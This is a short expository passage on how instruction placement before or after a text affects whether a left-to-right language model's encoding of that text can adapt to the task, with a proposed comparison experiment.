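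A network's encoding can be fixed or flexible depending on how people use it. Many language models process text from left to right. If the instruction comes before a passage, such a model can encode the passage to suit the task, much as an animal might retune its senses when it gets hungry. If the instruction comes afterwards, the model has to encode the passage before the task is specified, and only the later processing can adapt. This second case resembles the simulations by Berke and colleagues. Researchers could train two copies of a network on the same varied tasks, one with instructions first and one with instructions last, and compare how many distinctions each preserves in the passage. Because the tasks and the capacity would be the same, any difference would come from whether the encoding could adapt to the goal.
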